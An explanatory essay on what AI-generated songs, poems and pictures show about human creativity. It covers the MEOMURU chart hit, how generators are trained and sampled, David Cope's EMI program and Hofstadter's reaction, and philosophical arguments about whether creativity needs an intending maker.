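# What AI-made music, poems and pictures show about human creativity and intelligence

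## How machines make songs, poems and pictures, and what "creative" means

AI-made art is music, verse or imagery that comes largely from a generative model, a program that learns patterns from many existing works and produces new ones. Anyone can now type a short description into a website and get a finished song with vocals. Some philosophers and psychologists who study creativity think a machine's ballad shows that writing ballads was never very mysterious. Others reply that the machine hasn't created anything in the sense that matters.

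One such song, the rock ballad "The Adult I Dreamed Of", came out in June 2026 and spread as background music for short videos. It is by a project called MEOMURU, whose singer does not exist. On 13 November it reached No. 1 on the streaming platform Melon's Top 100, South Korea's most closely watched music chart, with no established fan base and no television promotion, as Pyo reported in *AI music tops local chart* (2026). On 29 November it also won the television music show Inkigayo. According to The Korea Daily's *AI musician Meomure* (2026), 4,883 of its 4,997 points came from digital streaming and only one came from viewers who voted in advance.

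Two professional composers, Lee Yong-seok and Choi Sung-hyuk, who record as Glorywave, made MEOMURU with Suno, a commercial service that turns text into songs. They wrote the lyrics, and Suno generated the melody, arrangement and voice. The composers then reworked the tune and chords and corrected the voice's unnatural Korean pronunciation. They have described in more detail a similar process for their next single, in which they generated melodies in Suno from their own lyrics, reshaped the promising passages in Cubase, a music-editing program, and fed the result back into Suno. Musicians then added live guitars, basses and choruses. The whole job took about a month.

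So the song that topped the chart was partly human work. The two men wrote the lyrics themselves, and the lyrics were a large part of what won over listeners in their thirties and forties. The critic Park Hee-a, quoted in The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026), took the No. 1 to mean that the public can no longer distinguish AI-generated music from human music. A chart position cannot establish that, because Glorywave had disclosed the AI vocals in the album description, and some listeners may have known and not minded.

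Most AI-made music never comes close to charting. The best running count comes from Deezer, a French streaming service whose software detects inaudible traces that generators leave in the sound. Fully AI-made tracks rose from roughly 10% of its daily uploads in January 2025 to 44% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), published in July, reports that the share passed half for the first time at its June peak, with about 90,000 such tracks arriving every day. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) gives the same daily figure for October and says that AI tracks exceed half of deliveries on peak days.

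Deezer sells its detector to other companies, which gives it an interest in the number, but companies that use their own detectors also find a large share of AI-made music. An Apple Music executive said that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service were fully AI-made, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*. SubmitHub, a service that sends new music to playlists and blogs, scanned over a million releases from one month. It classed 23.2% as fully AI-generated and another 15.3% as containing AI audio that people had modified, according to MusicRadar's *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI*.

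Fully AI-made tracks draw between 1% and 3% of streams on Deezer and less than 0.5% of listening on Apple Music. Deezer judged up to 85% of its AI streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. The company also keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, so their low share of streams partly reflects its own policy and is a poor measure of taste. Still, Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026) reports that, of some 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-made track in their playlists, while 74% of streaming users in an eight-country poll thought theirs had none. If these two groups are alike, at least three listeners in ten wrongly believe that their playlists contain no fully AI-made music.

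### Training and sampling

Every system of this kind is first trained and then sampled. In training, the program processes a very large body of existing work and adjusts its parameters, internal numbers of which there can be billions, to improve its predictions about that material. In sampling, the trained program uses its predictions to produce something new, partly at random.

A language model is a generative model that produces text one token at a time. A token is a short word or part of a longer one. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a stretch of text. A procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the probabilities reflect spelling, grammar, many facts, and a good deal about verse.

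Suppose someone asks for rhyming couplets about a harbour, and the first line ends with "night". The model computes probabilities for the next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. As the second line nears its end, "light" and "white" become probable, because most couplets in the training data rhyme. The model cannot take back a token, although many current models first write a long working text where they can try a line and drop it.

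The draw itself has a setting called temperature. Take a melody in C major that has just climbed to B, a note that in most Western tunes leads up to C. Imagine that a model gives three candidates for the next note: C with a probability of 70%, G with 20%, and F sharp, which lies outside the key, with 10%. Temperature changes these odds before the draw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then divides by the total so that the results again add up to one:

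new probability of a note = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all the candidates)

At a temperature of 2, this means taking square roots, which gives 0.84, 0.45 and 0.32. These add up to about 1.60, and dividing each by that total gives the right-hand column.

| Next note | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 91% | 70% | 52% |
| G | 7% | 20% | 28% |
| F sharp | 2% | 10% | 20% |

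At the low temperature setting the tune nearly always returns to C, while at the high one it leaves the key one time in five. Temperature changes the gaps between the notes' probabilities but not their ranking. Raising it is therefore a crude way to get novelty, because it makes the model's less probable options turn up more often. Whether the F sharp sounds inspired or wrong depends on the notes the model chooses next.

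Most AI-made pictures come from diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image remains. To train one, engineers add a known amount of random noise to a captioned picture, have the program estimate that noise from the noisy picture and the caption, and adjust the program's parameters to improve the estimate. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and a prompt, such as "a lighthouse in fog". It estimates the noise, subtracts a portion, and repeats, often a few dozen times. The early steps set the broad layout and the late ones the texture. Most of the randomness comes from the starting noise, so the same prompt with different noise gives a different lighthouse. Many systems also estimate the noise twice at each step, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerate the difference, which makes the picture match the prompt more closely.

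Song generators use both methods. Audio is particularly difficult because a CD-quality recording holds 44,100 numbers per second for each of its two channels. A separate program therefore first learns to compress audio into a much shorter code and to rebuild the sound from it almost unchanged. Some generators treat that code as a string of tokens and predict it piece by piece, as a language model does with text, using the description and lyrics as the opening context. Others run diffusion on the code, starting from noise as long as the intended song. In either case, the compression program then turns the new code back into audio. The result is a finished recording with voice and instruments together, unlike a composer's score, which musicians would still have to play.

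### Definitions of creativity

Most psychologists use the standard definition of creativity, under which something is creative if it is both original and valuable or fitting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Immanuel Kant is often cited as a forerunner because he held that works of genius must be exemplary as well as original, since there can be "original nonsense". A random string of notes fails the definition because it is worthless, and a perfect copy of a Chopin nocturne fails because it is not new. The definition sets no condition on who or what made the thing.

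Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist who wrote about computers and creativity for decades, added the requirement that creative ideas be surprising as well as new and valuable. This rules out a great deal of competent work. A blues guitarist can play a pleasant twelve-bar solo that nobody has ever played note for note without surprising anyone in the room. But a phrase can be routine to the person who wrote it and astonishing to the audience, and Boden's definition doesn't specify whose surprise counts.

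Boden also distinguished two senses of "new". Personal creativity produces something new to its maker, and historical creativity produces something new in all of history. A child who discovers unaided that "Frère Jacques" can be sung as a round, with one voice starting after the other, has been personally creative, although singers have known about rounds for centuries. Historical creativity is a special case of personal creativity, because anything new in history is also new to its maker. Boden thought personal creativity was the one to explain, since whether somebody else had the idea first makes no difference to what went on in the child's head.

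Boden then sorted creativity into three kinds, each with its own sort of surprise:

- **Combining** joins familiar things that people do not usually put together. For *The Grey Album* (2004) the producer Danger Mouse set Jay-Z's rapping over fragments of the Beatles' White Album. The surprise lies in the improbable pairing.
- **Exploring** finds new things within the rules of an existing style. Bach's *The Well-Tempered Clavier* works through preludes and fugues in all 24 major and minor keys, and a listener who knows the style can be surprised by a piece and still hear at once that it belongs.
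- **Transforming** changes the rules themselves, so that something becomes possible which the old style excluded. Around 1908 Arnold Schoenberg began to write music without a home key, and many who heard it did not think it was music.

The MEOMURU ballad is exploration at most, since it stays within a familiar kind of rock ballad. The same is true of nearly all songs people write.

### Three questions and three views

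Scientific American's *The Philosophy of Creativity* points out that people call a person, a process or a product "creative". Arguments about AI art easily confuse these meanings, so it helps to ask separately whether the work is good, whether its maker is creative, and whether either answer tells us something about people.

Listeners and critics judge whether a song is good, and its place in the charts does not settle the question. In August 2026, "Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, apparently became the first AI-generated hit on the US Hot 100. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) calls the song "genuinely terrible".

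A good work does not guarantee a creative maker, either. Wind chimes might play a lovely phrase that nobody has heard before, but few people would call the chimes creative. A product-first approach, which judges creativity by the finished work alone, has trouble explaining why not. Under a process-first approach, which considers how the work came about, the chimes clearly fall short. With MEOMURU, it is not even obvious who the maker is. The candidates are Glorywave, Suno, and the musicians whose recordings were used to train a generator. South Korean institutions have run into the same difficulty. The country's copyright law protects expressions of human thoughts and emotions. In August 2026, its main music copyright association introduced rules for registering AI-assisted songs with substantial human input, but withdrew them 22 days later. The association has received 892 applications and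 registered none.

A machine's output does not by itself show how people create. A player piano can play more notes at once than a pianist has fingers, but that does not change how we think about pianists. A song generator is a harder case because it learned from human recordings. Its success shows that those recordings contain enough patterns for a program to produce a passable ballad. Only evidence about songwriters can show whether they use the same patterns in the same way.

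There are three competing views on machine art and creativity. The first is that machine art shows human creativity is itself recombination, which means making something new by putting learned parts or patterns together in a new way. The second is that only a maker acting on conscious aims can be creative. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) call this requirement the intentional agency condition and reject it. They defend the third view, that creativity is an ability to produce new, valuable and surprising things, and that a system without conscious aims can have it.

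## The view that machine art shows human creativity to be recombination

Composing by recombination is older than computers. In the 1790s publishers sold a dice game under Mozart's name. For each bar of a waltz, the player threw two dice and used the total to choose from a table of ready-made bars for that position. Almost any series of throws gave a presentable waltz, because whoever devised the game had written the bars to fit together.

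People did not think less of Mozart for it, but Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, was harder to dismiss because this program worked on scores whose composers had never meant them to be taken apart. David Cope (1941–2025), a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, began work on it in 1981, when he had composer's block over an opera commission. A campus notice from UC Santa Cruz (1996) dates the working program to 1987. According to the essay *Sounds Like Bach* by Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, its early pieces were amateurish, but Cope moved on from short inventions and mazurkas to sonatas, concertos and symphonies.

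EMI still supports the recombination view better than today's song generators do, even though their recordings are far more convincing, because people could follow how EMI worked. Cope chose the scores it drew on and explained the rules for rearranging them in several books. Nobody can tell from a song generator's billions of parameters how much of a ballad is rearranged old material.

### How EMI composed

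To get a new mazurka, Cope supplied a set of Chopin's. The process then ran roughly as follows:

1. Cope entered each score as a list of notes, with numbers for each note's starting time, pitch, length and loudness, and put the pieces into a common key.
2. The program compared the pieces and looked for short patterns that turned up in more than one of them, allowing for small differences. Cope called these patterns signatures and took them to be the marks of a composer's style. The program kept them whole.
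3. It cut the remaining music into short fragments and labelled each one by its function in the original piece.
4. It took over the large-scale plan of an existing piece, put signatures in the kinds of places where the composer had used them, and filled the gaps with fragments whose labels allowed them to follow one another.
5. At every join it checked that the notes on either side connected as they would have in the source.

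Cope used five labels: statement, preparation, extension, antecedent and consequent. An antecedent leaves the listener expecting something, and a consequent supplies it. The label depends on the context as well as the notes. A C major chord may be a statement when it opens a piece and a consequent when it closes one. Cope also applied the labels at several levels, so a phrase had a function within its section, as a chord did within its phrase. The rules for what could follow what worked like a grammar, and Cope implemented them with a technique programmers had developed to analyse sentences.

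The joins are easiest to see in Bach's chorales, which are hymn settings for four voices. Suppose the program has placed a beat in which the voices sing, from top to bottom, G, D, B and G. In the chorale that beat came from, the next beat begins with A, D, C and F sharp. The program searches the other chorales for beats that begin with exactly those four notes and picks one. It then looks up the notes that begin the next beat in that chorale, and searches for those. At each join every voice makes a move that Bach wrote somewhere, although he may never have written the whole sequence.

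Cope found that chorales built from joins alone had phrases of odd lengths and no overall direction. He used the labels and the borrowed plan to fix this. Hofstadter compared the two requirements to those of a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece must fit its neighbours and show the right part of the picture.

### The Oregon concert

In October 1997 the University of Oregon tested EMI against a human composer. Steve Larson, who taught music theory there, wrote a two-part invention (a short keyboard piece that interweaves two melodies) in the style of Bach. His wife, the pianist Winifred Kerner, played it to an audience along with one piece by EMI and one by Bach. Hofstadter presided, and the listeners had to decide which was which.

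The listeners took EMI's piece for the Bach, Larson's for the computer's, and the real Bach for Larson's. Larson was hurt that they thought a computer had written his piece, according to The New York Times' *Undiscovered Bach? No, a Computer Wrote It* (1997). In another press report, *Silicon Bach*, he called it "very disconcerting" that a program could dupe people in this way.

The result is memorable, but it is weak evidence. There are six ways to match three pieces with three composers, and two of them get every piece wrong, so a person guessing at random would get all three wrong, as this audience did, one time in three. The concert also used only one piece by each composer, and the vote might have gone differently with another invention by Larson.

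Kerner, a good pianist, played all three pieces at Oregon. This made the comparison fair to EMI as a composer, but it also means that some of the expression the audience heard came from Kerner. Cope's earlier album, *Bach by Design*, was played by a Disklavier, a piano that plays itself from computer data. The Computer History Museum quotes Cope's complaint that the album's first three reviews were negative mainly because the performances sounded stiff.

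Cope had long played a version of this test with his audiences, called The Game, in which they sorted EMI's pieces from real ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Musical Creativity* (Hutson, 2016) reports that he gave it up because people found it too hard, and that nobody had studied it formally. Hofstadter held similar trials in his lectures. At the Eastman School of Music, he presented an EMI mazurka beside one by Chopin, and many of the theory and composition teachers mistook EMI's for the real one.

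### Hofstadter's predictions and what followed

Hofstadter had more at stake in these results than most people. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), his Pulitzer Prize-winning book about minds and machines, he predicted that a program would one day write beautiful music, but not soon. He held that music is a language of emotions, so a program would first need emotions as complex as ours. It would have to "wander around the world on its own" and know loneliness, longing and grief. He called it a "grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit" to suggest that a cheap mail-order "music box" might soon produce pieces that Chopin or Bach could have written.

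Hofstadter made a similar prediction about chess in the book. He thought that any program able to beat everyone would have general intelligence, and that it might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue, which did not have general intelligence, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, five months before the Oregon concert.

Hofstadter's prediction about music made an exception for "forgeries", meaning shallow imitations of the syntax of earlier music. So the question for him was whether EMI's pieces were more than forgeries.

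In the spring of 1995, Hofstadter found an EMI mazurka in one of Cope's books and played it on his piano. He had known Chopin's mazurkas for most of his life and felt sure that nobody could fool him. In *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*, he recalls noticing a few glitches and doubts that he would have taken the piece for a lost work by Chopin. But he would easily have believed that a graduate student who loved Chopin had written it. He found it slightly nostalgic and "not emotionally empty", and it didn't seem plagiarised to him. He was shaken, and telephoned Cope.

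A longer essay followed, *Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye – And Doing My Best Not to Flinch*, which Cope printed in his book *Virtual Music* (2001). There Hofstadter considers three unwelcome conclusions:

- Chopin is shallower than he had thought. If EMI could turn out piece after piece that spoke to him as Chopin's did, he could no longer trust that such music had to come from a deep human source. Chopin might have been a wonderfully fluent craftsman and not the deeply feeling artist Hofstadter had believed in since childhood.
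- Music is shallower than he had thought. If the trick worked for every composer, the fault would not lie with Chopin. Patterns of notes would be able to stir people without anyone's experience behind them.
- The human mind is shallower than he had thought. Hofstadter had treated music as the best evidence of how deep minds go, so a loss there would spread.

Hofstadter had long thought that people are machines of a kind, but he could not bear that the music which touched him most might come from something "thousands if not millions of times simpler" than a human brain. Others were angrier. Cope told Hutson that a musicologist in Germany had pushed him, stuck a finger in his face and accused him of killing music. Cope thought the man saw music as magic and did not want to hear how it worked.

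Hofstadter's alarm about language models came later. In The Economist in June 2022, he was still dismissive. He described asking OpenAI's language model GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt for the second time, and it gave him a date. A year later, in an interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, he spoke of the trauma of watching his core beliefs collapse. He said the new systems made him feel diminished and inferior, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind.

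Hofstadter didn't come to admire language models' prose, though. In The Atlantic in July 2023 he discussed a short text in which GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, explained in his voice why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He thought it sounded nothing like him and got the book's origins wrong. His judgments are awkward to cite as evidence, because a small program from the 1990s had very nearly satisfied him with its imitation of Chopin, while a vastly larger one failed to imitate his own style, the one he knew best.

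### From a moving mazurka to a shallower mind

Hofstadter did not set out his worry as a formal argument. Written as premises and conclusions, it goes like this:

1. Some of EMI's pieces move competent listeners in the way that human compositions do.
2. EMI composes by recombining fragments of existing scores, and it has no feelings and no experience of life.
3. So recombination without feeling can produce moving music. (From 1 and 2.)
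4. If recombination can produce moving music, then recombination is how human composers produce it.
5. So human composition is recombination, and the minds that do it are shallower than they seemed. (From 3 and 4.)

There is decent evidence for premise 1, since Hofstadter is about as competent a listener to Chopin as an amateur can be and did not want to be moved. But he played the mazurka himself, after decades of playing Chopin, and must have added the small delays and stresses that make a mazurka sound like one. Stephen Smoliar's *Computers Compose Music, But Do We Listen?* had raised this point a year earlier, arguing that music is "in the ear of the listener" and that the quality of a performance often matters more than where the composition came from. On that account, when a piece moves a listener, we learn that listeners can find feeling in a great many things, and perhaps little about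 composers.

Cope readily agreed. He held that the notes of any piece, including Chopin's, contain no feeling and that listeners supply it. This protects EMI from the charge that its music is hollow, but it also weakens the argument against Chopin. If listeners always supply the emotion, a moving piece was never good evidence of its composer's depth, and Hofstadter's discovery undermines only an inference he should not have made.

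A second weakness of Premise 1 is that Cope chose which pieces to print, record and send to concerts. A program that wrote one fine mazurka in fifty would sound like Chopin to anyone who heard only that one. Cope could answer by pointing to the 5,000 chorales in Bach's style that EMI produced in a single batch, which he put on his website for anyone to inspect. Human composers also discard work. Brahms said he threw away about twenty string quartets before he published one. But he judged those quartets himself, while EMI could not tell whether a finished mazurka was dull, so Cope had to judge its work.

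Premise 2 describes the program correctly but leaves out the Chopin scores it drew on. Chopin wrote the fragments, and the signatures went into the new piece whole, so critics say that whatever depth the mazurka has is borrowed. A person could cut up love letters and paste together a new one that made its reader cry, but it would be odd to conclude that love letters don't need love. In *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter gives a more careful version of this worry. He says that style has shallow and deep layers, and that someone might capture many of a composer's surface trademarks and still miss the essence. Listeners who respond to the trademarks may then wrongly believe that the piece has the deeper layers too.

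Cope replied that everybody copies from everybody, and that skill lies in how large a fragment one takes and how elaborately one combines the fragments. Chopin took the nocturne from the Irish composer John Field, his long singing lines owe a lot to Italian opera, and the mazurka was already a Polish dance. Cope also tried to get away from borrowed styles altogether. According to Pacific Standard's *Triumph of the Cyborg Composer*, he put EMI "to sleep" (in about 2004) and built a successor, Emily Howell. Its source material was music EMI had produced, and Cope approved or rejected its output until it had something like a style of its own. But Emily Howell still draws on Chopin and Bach indirectly, through EMI, and on Cope's musical judgment.

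If each composer only rearranges what earlier ones wrote, as the reply about copying suggests, it is unclear how there came to be any music to rearrange. A defender of the recombination view can answer that copying introduces small errors and chance variations, and that listeners keep the ones they like, much as natural selection builds new animals from old ones. That is reasonable, but it adds variation and selection to the account, so recombination is no longer the whole explanation. EMI had very little of either. It kept Chopin's patterns as they were, and it could not have invented the harmonies in his late mazurkas from a database of village dances.

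Premise 4 is the weakest part of the argument, because it is false as a general rule, as the player piano shows. Chess gives a closer parallel. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov looked at a few and relied on judgment trained over decades, yet they often chose the same moves. After 1997 the sensible conclusion was that playing chess at the highest level doesn't require general intelligence, though many people had assumed it did. Nobody concluded that grandmasters search 200 million positions a second. Similarly, EMI's success with mazurkas refutes Hofstadter's claim that moving music requires a maker with a life, but it doesn't show how Chopin worked.

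Premise 4 is plausible if it is weakened to the rule that we should not assume a richer process without evidence when a simple one is enough to explain a result. This is a good rule for judging an anonymous manuscript. It has less force for Chopin, because we have letters, sketches and testimony from his pupils and others who knew him, including accounts of how he agonised over single bars.

Even if composers do recombine, it does not follow that their creativity is shallow. "Recombination" covers both a throw of two dice and a person who has absorbed thousands of pieces, tries out a turn of harmony, hears that it is too sweet and looks for another. The two differ in how many parts there are, how the maker chooses among them, and what the choice responds to. Hofstadter would look for the depth in the choosing.

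### The argument after language models

Generative models have changed the evidence behind this view. EMI imitated a single composer from a few dozen scores that Cope had prepared by hand. A modern model learns thousands of styles from raw text or audio, without labels such as "antecedent". Its success therefore seems to be evidence about human work in general more than about any one composer. If a program trained only to predict what comes next can write a passable sonnet, then sonnets must be fairly predictable.

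Much of what people write is predictable, and this could be measured long before generative models existed. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess an English text letter by letter. From their guesses he estimated that each letter carries between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information, where one bit is the information in a coin toss. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely and independent of each other, each would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. By this measure English is roughly 73% to 87% predictable. Most of that predictability comes from spelling, grammar and stock phrases, which poems share with other writing, so a high figure for a poem doesn't show that the poem is formulaic. Its quality may lie in the less predictable part, or in a predictable word used at the right moment.

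Songwriters had also argued that songs follow formulas. The Australian comedy group Axis of Awesome built a famous medley out of dozens of hits that fit the same four chords. In a 2023 copyright trial in New York, Ed Sheeran played the jury a string of songs over the chords of "Thinking Out Loud" to show that the sequence it shared with Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On" was common property, and the jury found for him. In a related suit, a federal appeals court agreed in 2024 that such elements are basic building blocks, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. None of this evidence involves a machine, and it supports the modest claim, which few musicians would dispute, that most songs use a small common stock of chords and forms.

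Two books from 2025 go further. In *Language Machines* the literary scholar Leif Weatherby treats language models as evidence that language is a system of signs with its own patterns, which can generate meaningful text without a mind behind each sentence. He calls the habit of defining the human as whatever machines can't yet do "remainder humanism", and he thinks it is a losing strategy. Because he sees language as a shared cultural system, his argument implies that some of what readers credit to a poet belongs to the language the poet writes in. In *What Is Intelligence?* the computer scientist Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues from biology that prediction is the core of intelligence in brains and machines alike. He doesn't draw Hofstadter's gloomy conclusion from this. If brains also predict, then "it only predicts" is no insult, and the comparison is as good a reason to think more of the machine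 as to think less of the poet.

In *Is human creativity a myth?* (2026), the philosophical writer and teacher behind the newsletter elftheory outlines a seminar, first held in March 2025, on the possibility that no distinctly human or "organic" creativity exists. The writer leaves the question open. Part of the case comes from artists who gave up some control on purpose, such as composers of aleatoric music, who leave certain choices to chance, and the OuLiPo, a French group that writes under strict formal rules. Raymond Queneau, a founder of the group, published ten sonnets in 1961 with each line on its own strip of paper. Any first line can go with any second line, and so on through all fourteen, which gives a hundred trillion poems. Readers who turn the strips make poems that Queneau never saw. They can do so because he spent a long time making ten sonnets with the same rhymes and interchangeable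 grammar, so a reader who likes one of these poems has good reason to admire him for it.

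## The view that creativity needs a maker with intentions

Queneau deserves credit for sonnets he never saw because he planned the strips of verse that form them. Philosophers who think that only a maker with conscious aims can be creative would apply the same reasoning to all art. In their view, a work is creative because of how and why somebody made it, so the quality of machine output is no reason to think differently about human creativity. Even if Suno wrote a better ballad than any living songwriter, songwriting would be the same activity as before.

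This view rests on the intentional agency condition. Pearson and colleagues, who reject the condition, explain intentional agency as acting on goals that the maker consciously holds and wants to reach. A songwriter who wants the last verse to sound resigned, and keeps changing a chord until it does, meets the condition. The music generator Suno produces a resigned last verse when its training and the prompt make one probable, and hardly anyone thinks it wanted the verse to sound that way. The condition's defenders give different reasons for it, some much better than others.

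### Lovelace's remark

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace translated *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, an article by the Italian military engineer Luigi Menabrea about a mechanical computer that Babbage had designed but never finished. In her notes, she suggested that the engine might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music" if someone could express the relations between pitches in a form it could work on. She also warned that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". On this view, the engine would produce the music, but the credit would go to whoever had worked out the rules.

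That describes EMI fairly well, since Cope wrote its rules himself. It also describes AARON, a program the painter Harold Cohen used for decades to make drawings and paintings. Cohen did not call AARON creative, because it followed his rules, but he thought a newer version might be, because it could modify itself. *Playing By the Rules* (2018) objects that this self-modification also follows rules.

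A song generator is a less simple case. Its engineers specify how training adjusts the parameters, but they never write down how a rock ballad goes. Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, foresaw this. Turing (1950) described machines that learn by fixed rules while the rules they learn change, and he expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside. Whether song generators break Lovelace's rule depends on what "know how to order" means. If we know how to order a ballad only when we know how to write one, they break it every day. If knowing the steps of training is enough, the rule holds, but it no longer follows that the people who gave the orders came up with the ballad.

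Lovelace's own notes favour the looser reading. She wrote that nobody need have worked out a result beforehand, as long as someone knew the series of operations. She even imagined giving the engine arbitrary laws and getting results that people would not otherwise have thought of, although she considered this little more than a philosophical amusement. So it would not have troubled her that neither programmers nor users can foresee what a generator will produce. Turing said that machines often took him by surprise, and he expected critics to answer that the surprise was due to a creative act of his own. He rightly thought that this answer led back to the argument about consciousness. Lovelace's remark cannot show by itself that a process governed by rules never originates anything. People who repeat it today usually want to add that nothing in the machine meant the result.

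### Luck, praise and curiosity

Berys Gaut, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, imagines someone who accidentally spills paint onto a canvas in a studio, making a beautiful and original painting. The painting meets the standard definition of creativity because it is new and valuable, but Gaut says the person was lucky, not creative. Gaut also doesn't call a tree creative for its elegant canopy, because a tree has no beliefs or desires. On this account, creative people work with what Gaut calls flair. They have a purpose, understand their field, judge when its rules apply, and evaluate the work as they go.

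The spilt paint shows that pure luck isn't creative, but the clumsy visitor lacked skill as well as purpose, and repeating the accident would probably make only more messes. A song generator also has no purpose in Gaut's sense, yet it produces a competent ballad nearly every time someone asks for one. The paint example removes purpose and reliability together, so it can't show which of them matters. Philosophers who explain creativity as a kind of tuning or as an ability start from this gap. Helliwell's *Can AI Create with flair?* goes further and argues that even flair is possible for AI.

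The condition can also exclude human creativity. Many artists report working without a conscious plan, and some cannot explain afterwards how they did it. Paul McCartney woke up with the tune of "Yesterday" in his head and spent weeks asking people whether he had stolen it. If creativity requires a clear idea of the result in advance, McCartney was not creative that morning. Defenders can answer that he only needed to intend to make a song and to choose what to keep. He did both, since he recognised that the tune was good and worked on the lyrics until he had replaced his placeholder opening, "scrambled eggs". This is probably the best way to defend the condition. It puts less weight on having an idea and more on what the maker does with it, and it counts people who select and rework a generator's output, as Glorywave did, as creative while still excluding the generator.

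In *Attributing Creativity*, Paul and Stokes argue that a creative work must have a responsible agent behind it, because calling people creative praises them, and we do not properly praise people for things they are not responsible for. They say that "That sunset is creative" sounds like nonsense, and that "*Guernica* is creative, but no one is responsible for it" sounds like a contradiction. They add that an admirer asked why Jackson Pollock's *White Light* is creative will probably describe how he dripped and threw paint onto a huge canvas on the floor and walked about on it. They also imagine a world whose inhabitants produce art and tools by instinct, as easily as we breathe, and conclude that it contains no creativity.

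Paul and Stokes admit that none of these arguments is conclusive on its own. Pollock is an awkward example of conscious aims because he claimed to paint in a kind of trance, and he left handprints and cigarette butts on the canvas without noticing. The example of a world of instinctive makers will mostly persuade people who already accept the condition. Others may feel that someone who composed as easily as breathing would be the most creative person they had ever met.

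The premise about praise needs narrowing too, since we praise a singer's natural voice although nobody is responsible for having one. Paul and Stokes must mean the kind of praise that gives somebody credit, and their opponents dispute whether "creative" always does that. Still, the argument explains why a listener who loved the AI song "The Adult I Dreamed Of" and wanted to thank someone for it would write to Glorywave and not to Suno.

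Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, grants that AI models may produce new and valuable things, but argues that they lack both agency and curiosity. Curiosity here means a motivation to pursue epistemic goods such as knowledge and understanding. A songwriter who starts the chorus on the wrong chord to find out what happens is curious in this way, while a song generator that starts it on the same chord isn't trying to find anything out.

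It is doubtful that creativity requires curiosity, though curiosity is common among creative people. A widower can write a fine song out of grief without wanting to learn anything, and a jingle writer may want only the fee. Engineers have also trained game-playing programs with an extra reward for reaching situations that the programs predict badly, and they call this reward curiosity. Brainard could fairly reply that a bonus for bad predictions is not a wish to know, but that reply needs an explanation of what a wish to know is, which is about as hard to give as an explanation of what an intention is.

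### Answering to a community

Sean Kelly, a philosopher at Harvard, gave a social version of this view in MIT Technology Review in 2019. He focused on the highest kind of creativity, which changes a community's idea of what is good. According to Kelly, Schoenberg's music became a great innovation because people could see in it a vision of what music should be, and the new method of composing would not have been enough. If a program had printed the same scores in 1908, they would have been just as new, but no person would have been offering them as a vision of music, and listeners would have had little reason to keep trying to understand them.

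The board game Go offers a counterexample. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and commentators called its play creative. Professional players later adopted openings from such programs, though no program had argued for them. Kelly's defenders can reply that winning shows which moves are good in Go, while no similar test shows whether music needs a home key. That is fair, but it limits the argument to work that changes the standards, which Boden called transforming. Almost no human songs do that. Kelly's argument therefore leaves open whether a generator that writes ordinary ballads is doing what ordinary songwriters do.

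### Chiang's count of choices

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gives the best-known recent argument for this view in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), which describes art as the result of many choices. A writer chooses nearly every word, so a story of 10,000 words takes roughly 10,000 choices. A person who has a language model write that story from a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred, and the program must fill in the other 9,900. Chiang thinks it can do so by averaging other writers' choices, which is bland, or by imitating one writer, which is derivative.

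Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, replied within days. He thought that artists had good reason to be angry with AI companies but that their arguments did not always make sense. He considered AI art real but not revolutionary. Henry Oliver, author of the literary newsletter The Common Reader, objected that a user can prompt repeatedly and that the model's choices vary greatly with the prompt. If each word the user types counts as one choice, we can easily work out how Oliver's point affects Chiang's numbers.

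| What the user types to get a 10,000-word story | User's choices | Compared with writing the story |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt of 100 words | 100 | 1% |
| The same prompt, then 30 corrections of 50 words each | 1,600 | 16% |
| Instructions as long as the story | 10,000 | 100% |

Chiang accepts that users of these programs could make more choices. He imagines an image program that takes tens of thousands of words over many sessions, and says its user would deserve to be called an artist. He finds it harder to picture a program that needs a hundred thousand words of prompts to produce a different hundred thousand words of novel, though he allows that its user could perhaps be the author. He doubts that such a program would sell, because companies market these programs as producing far more than the user puts in, and few customers want a tool that takes as much work as writing the book.

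His example of a user who did the work is the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 and chose 20 for an exhibition at the Gagosian gallery. That is about 5,000 images for each one he showed. Picking one image out of 5,000 provides only log₂ 5,000, or about 12 bits of information. By Shannon's estimate for English, that is about as much as ten to twenty letters contain, or a few words of prompt.

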